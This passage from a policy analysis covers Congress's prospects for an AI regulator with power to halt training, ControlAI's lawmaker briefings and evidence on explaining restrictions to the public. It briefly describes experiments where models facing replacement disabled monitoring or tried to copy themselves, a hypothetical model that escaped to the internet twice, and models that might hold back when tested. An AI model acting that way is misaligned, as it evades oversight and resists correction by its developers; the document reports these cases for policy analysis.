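| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

With 259 seats, Democrats would have needed 31 House Republicans to override a veto. Two Louisiana races remain open, with runoffs on December 12 (Skinner 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). If Democrats win both, they will need 28.

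These figures assume that every seat is filled, every member votes and no Democrat defects. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting, so absences lower the number needed. If ten representatives stayed away, 284 votes would be enough. Ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes however many senators are absent.

To override a veto, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators, a quarter of the total, and about a sixth of House Republicans. That may be less unlikely than it sounds. Sarah Binder, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, says in Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* that a bill moderate enough to win four Republican senators might attract a dozen or more.

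Some Republicans already support parts of the idea. Cruz hopes for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", Hawley wrote a testing bill with a Democrat, and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which had 11 cosponsors by mid-November. But Republicans who support tests or a kill switch may not all vote for an agency that can halt training, and even fewer may vote to override a president of their own party.

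Trump might also sign a narrower bill. He has said he favors kill switches, though he warns against burdensome regulation. Congress could also add a provision creating a regulator to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defense bill, which legislators are already trying to use for chip controls. He could still veto it, but he would lose the rest of the bill too.

AI legislation must also compete for time in Congress. Democrats plan to spend their first 100 days on living costs, health care and investigations of the administration, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Chris Van Hollen promised to pursue basic AI safety legislation within 100 days if he became Senate leader, but Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer on December 1. Schumer's spokeswoman says AI will be a top priority.

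Democrats can begin investigations without any Republican votes. From January, their committee chairs can subpoena developers' incident records and demand the government's unpublished rules for reviewing models. The chairs can't order a company to stop a training run, but their investigations can reveal more about the harms such an order would have to prevent.

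## Explaining the risk to legislators

Many legislators who would vote on a frontier regulator know little about AI. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the British parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with it, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. She briefs legislators for ControlAI, the campaign group that wants governments to license AI training and ban superintelligence.

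Her briefings last about 45 minutes. In that time an advocate can make the whole argument that companies may build systems nobody can control and that this could cause human extinction. Alternatively, the advocate can start with harms legislators already recognize, such as fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs, and ask for protection against those.

### The whole argument or the familiar harms

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defends plain speaking in his essay *A Case for Courage, When Speaking of AI Danger* (2025). He thinks that if advocates seem embarrassed to mention extinction, legislators will treat it as an embarrassing idea.

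ControlAI has a practical reason for explaining the risk of superintelligence to legislators. Preventing superintelligence would take money and political effort, and Andrea (2026) argues in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that governments won't commit either without understanding what they are preventing. A legislator who has heard only about fraud has little reason to let an agency stop a training run. Legislators also notice when an advocate's message changes from one audience to the next, which can damage trust.

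Advocates can show legislators familiar harms without relying on a theory of superintelligence. In April 2026, researchers from a federally backed counterterrorism center gave members of the House Homeland Security Committee an interactive demonstration of AI models without safeguards, according to the committee's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026). Members saw how such models could help someone plan a school shooting or a bombing. Afterward, Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called the demonstration "very scary" and wanted guardrails, as Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026) reports.

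Extreme claims can also damage an advocate's credibility. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), a senior House Democrat says that people who bring such predictions usually undermine themselves. Some researchers also object to such claims on principle. In 2023, responding to a letter that called for a pause in AI development, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues argued that hypothetical dangers distract from harms people already suffer, such as the exploitation of workers.

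Legislators often discuss immediate concerns about AI together with catastrophic risks. At the April roundtable that AP covered, they went from fake pornography and chatbots handling government data to fears of destruction.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI started without contacts in Parliament. It wrote to members and asked each one to sign a public statement. The statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and chief executives have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and that superintelligent systems would "compromise national and global security". Signatories ask Britain to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI.

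In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez counts 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126, and only staff attended the other 14. Of the whole sample, 42 percent were from the House of Commons, 35 percent from the House of Lords, and 22 percent from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. One in three of the legislators she had met had signed by May 2025, and about one in two had by early 2026, when there were more than 100 signatories.

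An unknown advocate who says that AI could cause extinction has to prove it on the spot, so she begins by showing the legislator the 2023 expert statement and its signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Then she explains that engineers don't write a model's behavior line by line, that companies are building agents that act on their own, and that models have schemed against their developers in experiments. She points out that bridges, medicines and aircraft must meet safety standards before the public uses them.

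The objections she hears are mostly sensible. Some legislators suspect that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors. She replies that scientists who aren't seeking investment share the concern, and that some employees gave up valuable shares to speak out. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop a dangerous project, so she asked whether boards always prevent harm.

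Early on, several staffers and members told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". García Martínez concludes that campaigners should require much more evidence to give up a central message than to change a detail. After a parliamentarian interrupted to ask what one person could do about so large a problem, García Martínez began suggesting a next step earlier in meetings. She also found that party mattered less than personal background, and that after 40 or 50 signatures existing supporters began to bring in colleagues.

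### How much the signatures prove

Nobody without ties to ControlAI appears to have evaluated the campaign. The closest to an independent evaluation is lgonza's post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, which compares the campaign with eight other British ones. Its two writers disclose that they belong to a group that some ControlAI staff helped found, and that much of their data came from ControlAI.

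They count 125 signatories by May 5, 2026, and rank the campaign among the fastest in their sample. That ranking depends partly on the campaign's start date, which they put at December 2024, but García Martínez says ControlAI was already asking for signatures in September.

| Campaign | Parliamentarians | Time | Per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, counted from December 2024 | 125 | 16 months | 94 | Two debates and a proposed amendment |
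| ControlAI, counted from September 2024 | 125 | 20 months | 75 | The same |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 | Contributed to the 2016 referendum |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | No law |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | Climate Change Act 2008 |

Either way, the pace is impressive for about three full-time staff. But Zero Hour has nearly twice as many supporters and has not got a law passed, so signatures alone are a poor guide to what Parliament will do.

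lgonza gives the share who signed after a meeting as 48.5 percent. That is a share of people who agreed to a briefing, who were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the invitation. It also doesn't account for all the signatures. The campaign held a little over 160 meetings, and

0.485 × 160 = 78,

so unless many meetings included several legislators, dozens of people signed without first hearing the argument in person. The rise from one in three to one in two might reflect a better pitch, the reassurance of colleagues' names or the news. García Martínez herself mentions the spread of sexualized deepfakes, which led some parliamentarians to ask whether existing law was adequate. In those cases a familiar harm may have prepared them for the larger argument.

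ControlAI's results refute the prediction that nobody would sign. But ControlAI did not try a milder message on a similar group of legislators, so the results can't show that talking about extinction works better than talking about cyberattacks.

The British statement also asks for less than ControlAI's real goal, which makes it easier to sign. Signatories endorse binding regulation, which the Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto, and the statement's sentence on extinction only reports what experts have said. The Canadian version, in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, asks for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence. More than 30 Canadian legislators support it, according to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*. One of them signed on behalf of all Bloc Québécois MPs, so the total may include people who never attended a briefing.

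Some supporters have done more than sign. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and signatory, proposed an amendment that would let a cabinet minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI models in an emergency. ControlAI helped to draft it, so the evidence connecting its briefings to this proposal goes beyond timing. But the House of Commons had not considered the amendment by May, and a British shutdown power could not shut down a model running on computers in the United States.

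ControlAI has mostly met backbenchers, while the industry has met ministers. lgonza found that ministers had 530 meetings with AI companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. Because the government controls most of what Parliament passes, access to ministers may matter more than the number of signatures.

In the United States, ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices by May 2026. It asks them for a global ban on superintelligence and says it does not support moratoriums on data centers. This keeps the message consistent, but it gives up the part of the AI debate that moved most voters in November.

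### What Congress did after seeing Mythos

In May 2026, Anthropic executives showed the House Homeland Security Committee a current system rather than arguing about future ones. GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) reports that they had Mythos look for software flaws while members watched. The same day, the chairman of the cybersecurity subcommittee said he was planning a hearing, and Democrats asked for a classified briefing, according to CyberScoop.

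The hearing took place in June. In November Republicans on the committee introduced four bills, which ExecutiveGov describes:

- The ROOT CAUSE Act would set up its investigations board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, with no power to regulate.
- The AI INSIGHT Act would help civilian agencies monitor AI agents on their own networks and shut them off.
- The SECURE IT Act would write into law the Department of Homeland Security's responsibility for protecting the information-technology sector.
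- The BRIDGE AI Act would create a pilot program to bring AI specialists into the cybersecurity agency.

None of the bills would restrict how a company develops a model. Members wrote them to protect software after watching a tool find weaknesses in it. In June the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee supported testing and guardrails but added, "I don't think we should slow down", in remarks published by the committee.

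The committee said the demonstration had reinforced the urgency of protecting federal agencies, which is some evidence that it mattered. But the committee had already held a hearing on AI and security in December 2025, before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos. President Trump's June order then gave the cybersecurity agency similar priorities, and the Hugging Face break-in followed in July. The demonstration probably strengthened an existing interest in cyber defense rather than creating one.

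A company that gives a demonstration chooses what to show, and showing that its product is dangerous also shows that it is powerful. *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reports one expert's view that Anthropic's warnings are hype. When Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark met the committee in March, the subjects included how others copy advanced models, a problem that costs Anthropic money (Thomas, 2026, *Anthropic's Clark Briefs Lawmakers Amid Suit*). Legislators could instead ask CAISI or a university to run the demonstrations. They could also ask to see an agent trying to leave its test environment, which is more relevant to whether an agency should be able to stop a test.

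### Warnings from researchers and employees

MIRI takes the full argument to the general public. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them and so can't choose what the systems will pursue. They argue that if a system much more intelligent than people had goals that conflicted with theirs, the system would win. They want governments to stop superintelligence from being built anywhere. A book can make this case from the beginning, but few legislators will read one before a vote. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, testified in a series of Canadian parliamentary hearings. Andrea attributes the hearings to ControlAI's briefings.

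In July 2023 Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified before the US Senate subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley. Russell said that regulators should force systems off the market if they broke into other computers or copied themselves. The two senators published their licensing framework about six weeks later. But Altman had already proposed licensing to them in May, so it isn't clear from the timing whose testimony persuaded them.

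The warning with the most visible effect came from Jacob Coxon, a much less famous researcher. On September 8, 2026, he left Anthropic, gave up his shares and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two former colleagues publicly agreed. Dozens of members of Congress then called for action, Solender reports, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. A communications adviser said this was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished. If so, three years of testimony and briefings had reached only a minority of politicians.

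Employees of AI companies have also made their case in a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. A joint letter is harder to dismiss as one person's grievance, but legislators can't question it as they can a witness.

After Coxon's warning, legislators mostly pressed for action on ideas that already existed. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act both date from July, and Sanders and Casar announced their ban five days before he resigned. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders asking them to advance AI legislation. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* quotes the letter's organizer, Don Beyer, as citing both recent cyberattacks by AI agents and warnings from researchers.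 The warnings therefore influenced some legislators, but nobody can say how much they would have achieved without the break-in.

Senator Ted Cruz called the danger "scary stuff" on television, yet he and David Sacks shared posts in which people asked whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofit groups that have ties to Anthropic staff. Coxon said the decision was his own.

### The case for a power to stop AI development

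A legislator who votes for a regulator will eventually have to defend it without a list of famous names. The reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. AI models are quickly becoming more capable.
2. Developers can't yet show that they can control the most capable ones.
3. A model can do serious harm before its release.
4. Companies in competition spend too little on safety.
5. A public agency with the power to stop dangerous work would prevent more harm than it caused. (This is the weakest premise.)
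6. Congress should therefore create one.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would cover a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which a cyberattack could cause, so the argument for that power does not depend on human extinction. Extinction would be a far larger harm, so a smaller probability of it would justify a stop, but an argument based on it also assumes that people could never regain control of an escaped system. The case for a permanent ban on superintelligence depends on something like that assumption, while the case for a 45-day suspension does not. An advocate who wants only the suspension power can therefore start with cyberattacks and still answer honestly when a legislator asks about extinction.

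A legislator skeptical about rising capability might say that Mythos is good at finding software flaws but may be mediocre at much else, and that trends in capability eventually end. Both points count against confident forecasts of superintelligence. They matter less for the risk of cyberattacks, because the ability to find software flaws already exists.

The claim about control rests partly on experiments like those in Apollo Research's *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), which ControlAI uses in its briefings. Researchers gave models a goal and let them discover that their developers planned to replace them. Some models disabled what they took to be monitoring, or tried to copy themselves to another server. A skeptic can fairly object to treating these results as evidence of rebellion, because the researchers had set up the opportunity and, in many of the tests,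 told the models to pursue the goal at all costs. But the claim is only that developers lack proof that they can control their models, and OpenAI lost track of its own agents for days in July.

That break-in is also the best evidence that harm can come before release, because the main model involved was a research prototype. A skeptic would reply that nobody was injured and that California is already suing. To justify a power to stop training, supporters have to argue that a later incident could be much worse. That is plausible, but it extrapolates from a single attack and a few similar ones at Anthropic.

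House Speaker Mike Johnson disputes the premise about competition. He told CNN that Congress is "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people building the technology. Companies do have reasons to be careful, and Anthropic held Mythos back from general release without an order. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the company is worth $1 trillion, and a precaution that costs $5 billion would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth

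0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

to the world, but at most

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

to the company. A company that considered only its own losses would refuse a precaution worth twice its price, even with no competitors, and competition adds to the temptation.

The premise about the agency is the weakest because it has so little evidence behind it. American officials have forced a company's newest models offline only once, when they acted against Anthropic in June, and that probably prevented no harm. Skeptics can also argue that officials know less than the engineers they would overrule, that a president could misuse the power, and that Chinese developers would keep working. Short-term orders, court review and published reasons would reduce these dangers, but nobody has tried them on a frontier developer.

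A legislator who accepts everything except this premise has good reason to vote to require incident reports, guarantee access for government testers and perhaps authorize correction orders. When officials are wrong, these powers do less damage than the power to stop a training run. They would also create a record of how often the agency's technical judgments were right, which Congress could examine before granting that power.

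## Explaining restrictions to the public

Most citizens would learn about a restriction from a headline or from a product that had stopped working, while legislators can hear the case for a regulator in a 45-minute briefing. An agency that halts a model has to explain both why such models can be dangerous and why it stopped this one now. Most experiments on AI risk messages cover only the general danger. Evidence on how to explain a particular decision comes mainly from other public bodies, such as schools, police forces and health agencies.

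### How arguments change people's estimates of the risk

Critics say that warnings about extinction from AI distract people from the harms it already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none.

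Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. Participants consistently thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophe. In one experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. This was a possible sign of distraction, but a larger follow-up found no such drop. The follow-up is good evidence that a few headlines don't strongly distract people from immediate harms, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of campaigning.

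Longer arguments aren't necessarily more persuasive. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll in which Americans estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, read one argument, and estimated again. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Twenty percent of participants raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and the rest kept it the same. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy about AI's contribution to music, and participants rated it the third most compelling. People's reports of what convinces them are therefore a poor guide to what changes their minds.

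The argument from expert opinion did worst. It mentioned a 5 percent chance of extinction, but participants had started with an average estimate of 24 percent, so the figure may have led some of them to lower their estimates.

A live event had a larger effect on a much friendlier audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. It rose by 12 points among people who had heard only a little about the subject and fell by 4 points among the ten self-described experts, although only two of them changed their answer. The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

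### Counterarguments and time

In the first round of its poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. At Harvard, Kestin also put counterarguments to Soares, yet estimates rose. One likely reason is that Soares could answer them. An agency should therefore expect that listing objections without answering them will weaken its case, but it should still include the objections because the company and its allies will raise them anyway, and may do so persuasively. In a test on 2,004 British adults, Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) found that a modest promise of better health services made a more persuasive case for AI than dramatic visions of the future.

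Neither study checked whether the changes lasted. In research on persuasion about other subjects, such changes fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), skilled human persuaders moved opinions by 7.3 percentage points, but when researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026, the effect was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that the effects of chatbot conversations lasted longer, with 36 to 42 percent of the change remaining after a month. If an agency explained a 45-day order only on the first day, much of the public understanding it gained would probably fade before the order ended.

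### From worry to support for a policy

People can become more worried about AI without wanting a new law, and can want one for reasons other than fear of catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on sessions in July and August 2026 in which groups of conservatives and liberals turned dials to show their reactions to messages. One argument for safety guardrails worked with men and women of both ideologies. It moved from familiar problems, such as jobs and harm to children, to the Hugging Face break-in and then to future catastrophes. Because the argument combined all three, its success doesn't show that fear of catastrophe persuaded people. Focus groups are also too small to show how common these reactions are.

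Few studies measure both worry about AI and support for a policy. In a pilot study by Wilson, participants read a three-minute article on superintelligence. Afterward, 52 percent said they had become at least moderately more concerned, and 56 percent said they had become at least moderately more supportive of federal regulation. But participants were judging how much their own views had changed, and many may have guessed what the researcher hoped to hear. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for AI policies in one experiment, but their main results are about perceptions of risk.

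Support for an agency was already high in many countries before the events of 2026. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* reports that in spring 2024 majorities in all 11 countries surveyed wanted an independent authority to monitor generative AI. When the survey described different effects on jobs, demand for strict rules on workplace AI was highest if companies cut jobs without making extra profit, and fell sharply if AI also created new jobs. This suggests that people judge a rule partly by who gains and loses from it, which is information that a warning about danger does not include.

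Voters can also continue to support rules after hearing a direct objection. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), likely voters chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative the survey offered. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that voters still preferred rules when told that America might lose its lead. However, respondents lose nothing by accepting this trade-off in a survey, and they are likely to be more comfortable with "standards" than with a "shutdown".

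Campaigners need people to act as well as agree. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, had 1,063 Americans repeatedly choose the most and least compelling of four messages. The messages about jobs and children did best, the one about weapons of mass destruction came next, and the one about existential risk did worst. The weapons message appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The method only ranks messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked message might increase support for regulation. The post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a larger, randomized trial by the research group Social Change Lab, with 3,467 British adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14.

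But messages that people call compelling may not move them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation's effect on people's opinion of a petition did not predict its effect on whether they signed. Vivid stories may also be compelling without increasing support for policies. One study of AI risk, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, found that a story with an identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent was the most compelling. But *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) compared personal letters from an imagined future with a factual report on climate change, and found that the letters did not increase support for climate policies.

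These rankings matter less to an agency than to a campaign, because an agency mainly needs people to accept its decision. It also can't choose which risk to talk about. If it stopped a model because of a danger to the power grid, it would mislead people by talking about jobs instead just because jobs do better in message tests. Plain facts may be enough to gain acceptance. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,500 workers in which factual information changed views on the use of AI in government, while working under an "AI boss" barely changed them.

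### Whether reasons make a decision easier to accept

Giving reasons for a restriction helps people accept it, but less than getting the decision they wanted. In the many experiments reported in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), by Peter Esaiasson, Mikael Persson and colleagues, a fair procedure made people more willing to accept a decision, but whether the outcome suited them mattered far more. A company that has lost a training run or customers who have lost a product will not be grateful for a well-written explanation. The explanation can do more to persuade the many people who have no stake in the model.

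An agency can gain legitimacy without opening its meetings to the public. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), Jenny de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin and colleagues asked Swedes to judge imaginary decisions in schools. Officials gained legitimacy when they decided behind closed doors and then carefully justified the decision. Opening the discussion itself added more legitimacy only when it came close to an ideal of reasoned debate. This suits an AI agency, which could rarely hold an emergency meeting in public.

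The agency must explain why it imposed each particular restriction, and publishing extensive test logs would be no substitute. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested reactions to an algorithm that had refused a visa or flagged someone for welfare fraud. Explaining the reasons for the decision increased trust more than opening the algorithm to inspection, although the effects varied between the two cases.

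Field trials in which police explained their actions to drivers have had mixed results. In Queensland, Australia, officers at some roadside breath tests followed a script that explained why they were stopping drivers and invited questions. Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers who heard the script thought better of the police than those who went through the usual procedure. Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford reported in 2015 that in a similar trial in Scotland, drivers' satisfaction and trust in the officers fell relative to the comparison group. A script can sound insincere or replace a better approach that officers already used.

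Openness can also lower trust by drawing attention to an unpleasant choice. In *Do We Really Want to Know?* (2011), de Fine Licht showed Swedes how officials set priorities in health care, and their trust in the health system tended to fall. One explanation is that many had not thought about rationing before. An agency could lower trust in the same way by stating that it accepted a small chance of disaster to save a company money. In an experiment in the Netherlands and South Korea, Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues (2013) found that transparency had little effect on trust in government and sometimes reduced it, more strongly in South Korea.

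Hiding bad news is still worse in the long run. In 2021, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Openness about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and encouraged conspiracy theories.

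Officials can admit uncertainty and lose little trust if they use numbers. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, and found that a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal statement of uncertainty reduced it more. An agency should therefore state a risk as "5 to 15 percent" rather than call it "a possible risk".

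### How American regulators explained a vaccine pause

On April 13, 2021, the Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. In a joint statement, they reported six cases of a rare clotting disorder, all in women between 18 and 48, among more than 6.8 million doses. They explained that they were acting on so few cases because doctors needed to know about the disorder at once. Heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients. The agencies also told recently vaccinated people which symptoms to watch for.

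Outside advisers discussed the evidence at public meetings, and the agencies lifted the pause on April 23 with a new warning for younger women. By then they knew of 15 cases among about 8 million doses. A KFF poll that month found that only 46 percent of Americans were confident this vaccine was safe, well below the figures for its two competitors. Critics could fairly say the pause discouraged some people from getting a useful vaccine during a pandemic.

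Still, the concern was sound, and in May 2022 the Food and Drug Administration restricted the vaccine because of the same disorder. When a product has a real defect, lower confidence in it doesn't mean that communication failed. Nobody knows how people would have reacted to an unexplained pause, but rumors of secret deaths would have been hard to answer. When the Commerce Department forced Fable offline in 2026 without publishing its reasons, customers had to rely on Anthropic's account.

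### A statement of reasons for a halted model

American courts would require an agency to give reasons, but a record that ordinary people would never read can satisfy a judge. A statement of reasons tells the public why an agency acted, what evidence it relied on, and what would change its decision. The outline below shows one for the hypothetical training run in Texas, where a model that can attack power grids has twice reached the internet. All the figures are imaginary.

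| Part of the statement | What the agency would publish |
|---|---|
| What it found | In 20 attempts on a replica of a power company's network, the model took control of the switches 11 times. It reached the internet on March 3, and again on March 9 after the company had closed the first route. |
| How certain it is | The agency is confident in the test results. It puts the chance of a serious attack during the next 45 days of training at 5 to 15 percent. This is the judgment of eight examiners, with no past cases to check it against. |
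| What harm could follow | A blackout lasting several days, with losses of about $4 billion and danger to hospital patients. |
| Why a lesser measure would not do | The company has already tried disconnecting the model, and it found another route. Stronger barriers will take about 30 days to install. |
| What stays secret, and who has checked it | The method of attack and the names of the vulnerable equipment, for up to 90 days while manufacturers make repairs. An independent laboratory repeated the tests, and the agency's inspector general read the whole file. One of the laboratory's three reviewers thought supervised training could continue. |
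| What would lift the order | The model fails to escape from the new environment in 200 attempts. Otherwise the order ends after 45 days, unless the agency publishes new reasons. |

Publishing the figures lets critics say exactly where they disagree. Suppose that a needless 45-day stop would cost $100 million. Using the formula for the two ways a regulator can be wrong, the agency should act if the probability of harm is above

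$100 million ÷ ($100 million + $4 billion) = 2.4 percent.

Even the lowest estimate, 5 percent, is above that threshold. But if the company showed that an attack would do only $500 million of damage, the threshold would rise to about 17 percent, and the agency's own reasoning would no longer justify the order.

The condition for lifting the order has a similar basis. If the model could escape in 1.5 percent of attempts, the chance of 200 failures in a row would be

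0.985^200 = 0.05,

so 200 failures are good evidence that the true rate is lower than that. They would be weaker evidence if the model recognized that it was in a test and held back, so examiners would also need to look for signs of this in its logs.

A legislator would need to know what power the agency had used, what alternatives it had rejected and how Congress could check its work. The summary sent to a committee might read:

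> We have used our emergency power to suspend one training run for 45 days. The model broke into a replica of a power network in 11 of 20 tests. It has also reached the internet twice, the second time after the company tried to prevent it. We rejected supervised training because stronger barriers will not be ready for 30 days. The delay will cost the company about $100 million. Your committee can read the classified file and question the reviewer who disagreed with us.

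For a citizen, the same decision could be explained this way:

> We have told a company to stop training a new AI model for up to 45 days. In tests, the model could break into the kind of computers that run the power grid, and it has twice got onto the internet without permission. We know of no attack on a real power company. We estimate that the chance of one would be between 5 and 15 in 100 if training continued now. An attack could leave people without electricity for days. You do not need to do anything, and the AI products you use will keep working. We will report again in two weeks, even if nothing has changed.

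Both summaries give the same estimate of the danger, either in the text or in an attached statement, so nobody can accuse the agency of alarming one audience and reassuring the other. If the agency had instead stopped a public product, the citizen's version would have to begin with when customers might regain access.

### Keeping dangerous details secret

If an agency announces that a model can attack power grids, hostile governments learn that such an attack is possible, even if the agency withholds the method. The United States faced this problem in August 1945, when it published the Smyth Report on how it had built the atomic bomb. The report left out many engineering details and gave citizens a basis for debating nuclear policy, but Soviet scientists studied a Russian translation.

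The agency can reduce the danger by describing what the model achieved but not how it did so. Software researchers already work like this. Google's Project Zero normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In a few cases, such as a new way to make a pathogen, even naming the type of weakness could help an attacker. The agency would then have to publish less and let more outsiders with security clearances examine the file. It could still publish the outside reviewers' verdict and explain its own procedures, unlike the government, which did not publish the procedures for its 2026 model reviews.

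Secrecy may make officials more persuasive than they deserve to be. Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd found in *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014) that people gave more weight to foreign policy information when they believed it was secret. Citizens might therefore trust a classified finding that they would consider weak if it were public, which is a good reason to have someone outside the agency check it.

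### Alarm

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* complained of "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". *Big bang, low bar* disputes this and defends serious discussion of such risks. Experiments give little sign that the warnings cause panic, since the headlines Hoes and Gilardi tested changed ratings only slightly. But those headlines were about distant risks. If officials announced that a particular model could cut off the electricity, some people might buy generators or withdraw cash, and the developer's investors might sell their shares.

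The British government's handling of mad cow disease shows the danger of playing down a risk. For years officials assured people that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister tried to feed his young daughter a burger in front of cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to humans. A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips later found that officials had not lied, because they believed the risk was remote. But in trying to prevent an overreaction, they had reassured the public so strongly that people felt betrayed by the announcement.

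An agency can limit alarm by saying what has not happened and what people should do, as the vaccine regulators did with their list of symptoms. It should also avoid mentioning extinction in an order about a blackout, because extinction is not the reason for the order.

### When the predicted harm does not come

False alarms reduce credibility. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that American tornadoes killed more people in places where earlier warnings had more often been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate went with 12 to 29 percent more deaths. The public would probably also stop listening to an agency that stopped a model every few weeks and never found anything wrong.

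Warnings work better when they state a probability. In a 2015 study by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people decided whether to salt a town's roads on cold nights, using a forecast and advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly lowering the rate of false alarms made no significant difference, but adding the probability of freezing led people to follow the advice more often and make better decisions. An agency that warns of a 10 percent chance of an attack is also telling the public that an attack probably won't happen.

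Officials damage themselves more when they can't change course. In 1976, after a soldier died of swine flu at Fort Dix in New Jersey, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when the government stopped the program because of reports of a paralyzing disorder. The pandemic never came. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May recount in *Thinking in Time* (1986) that Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, had asked at an early meeting what new evidence would change his colleagues' minds, but nobody pursued the question. An agency would have to answer that question on the first day, in the last line of its statement of reasons.

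### Evidence of a disaster that did not happen

An agency will also struggle to prove that a successful order was necessary. If it stops the Texas run and no harm follows, supporters will say that the order worked and critics will say that the model was harmless. Both sides expected this result, so it can't show which of them is right.

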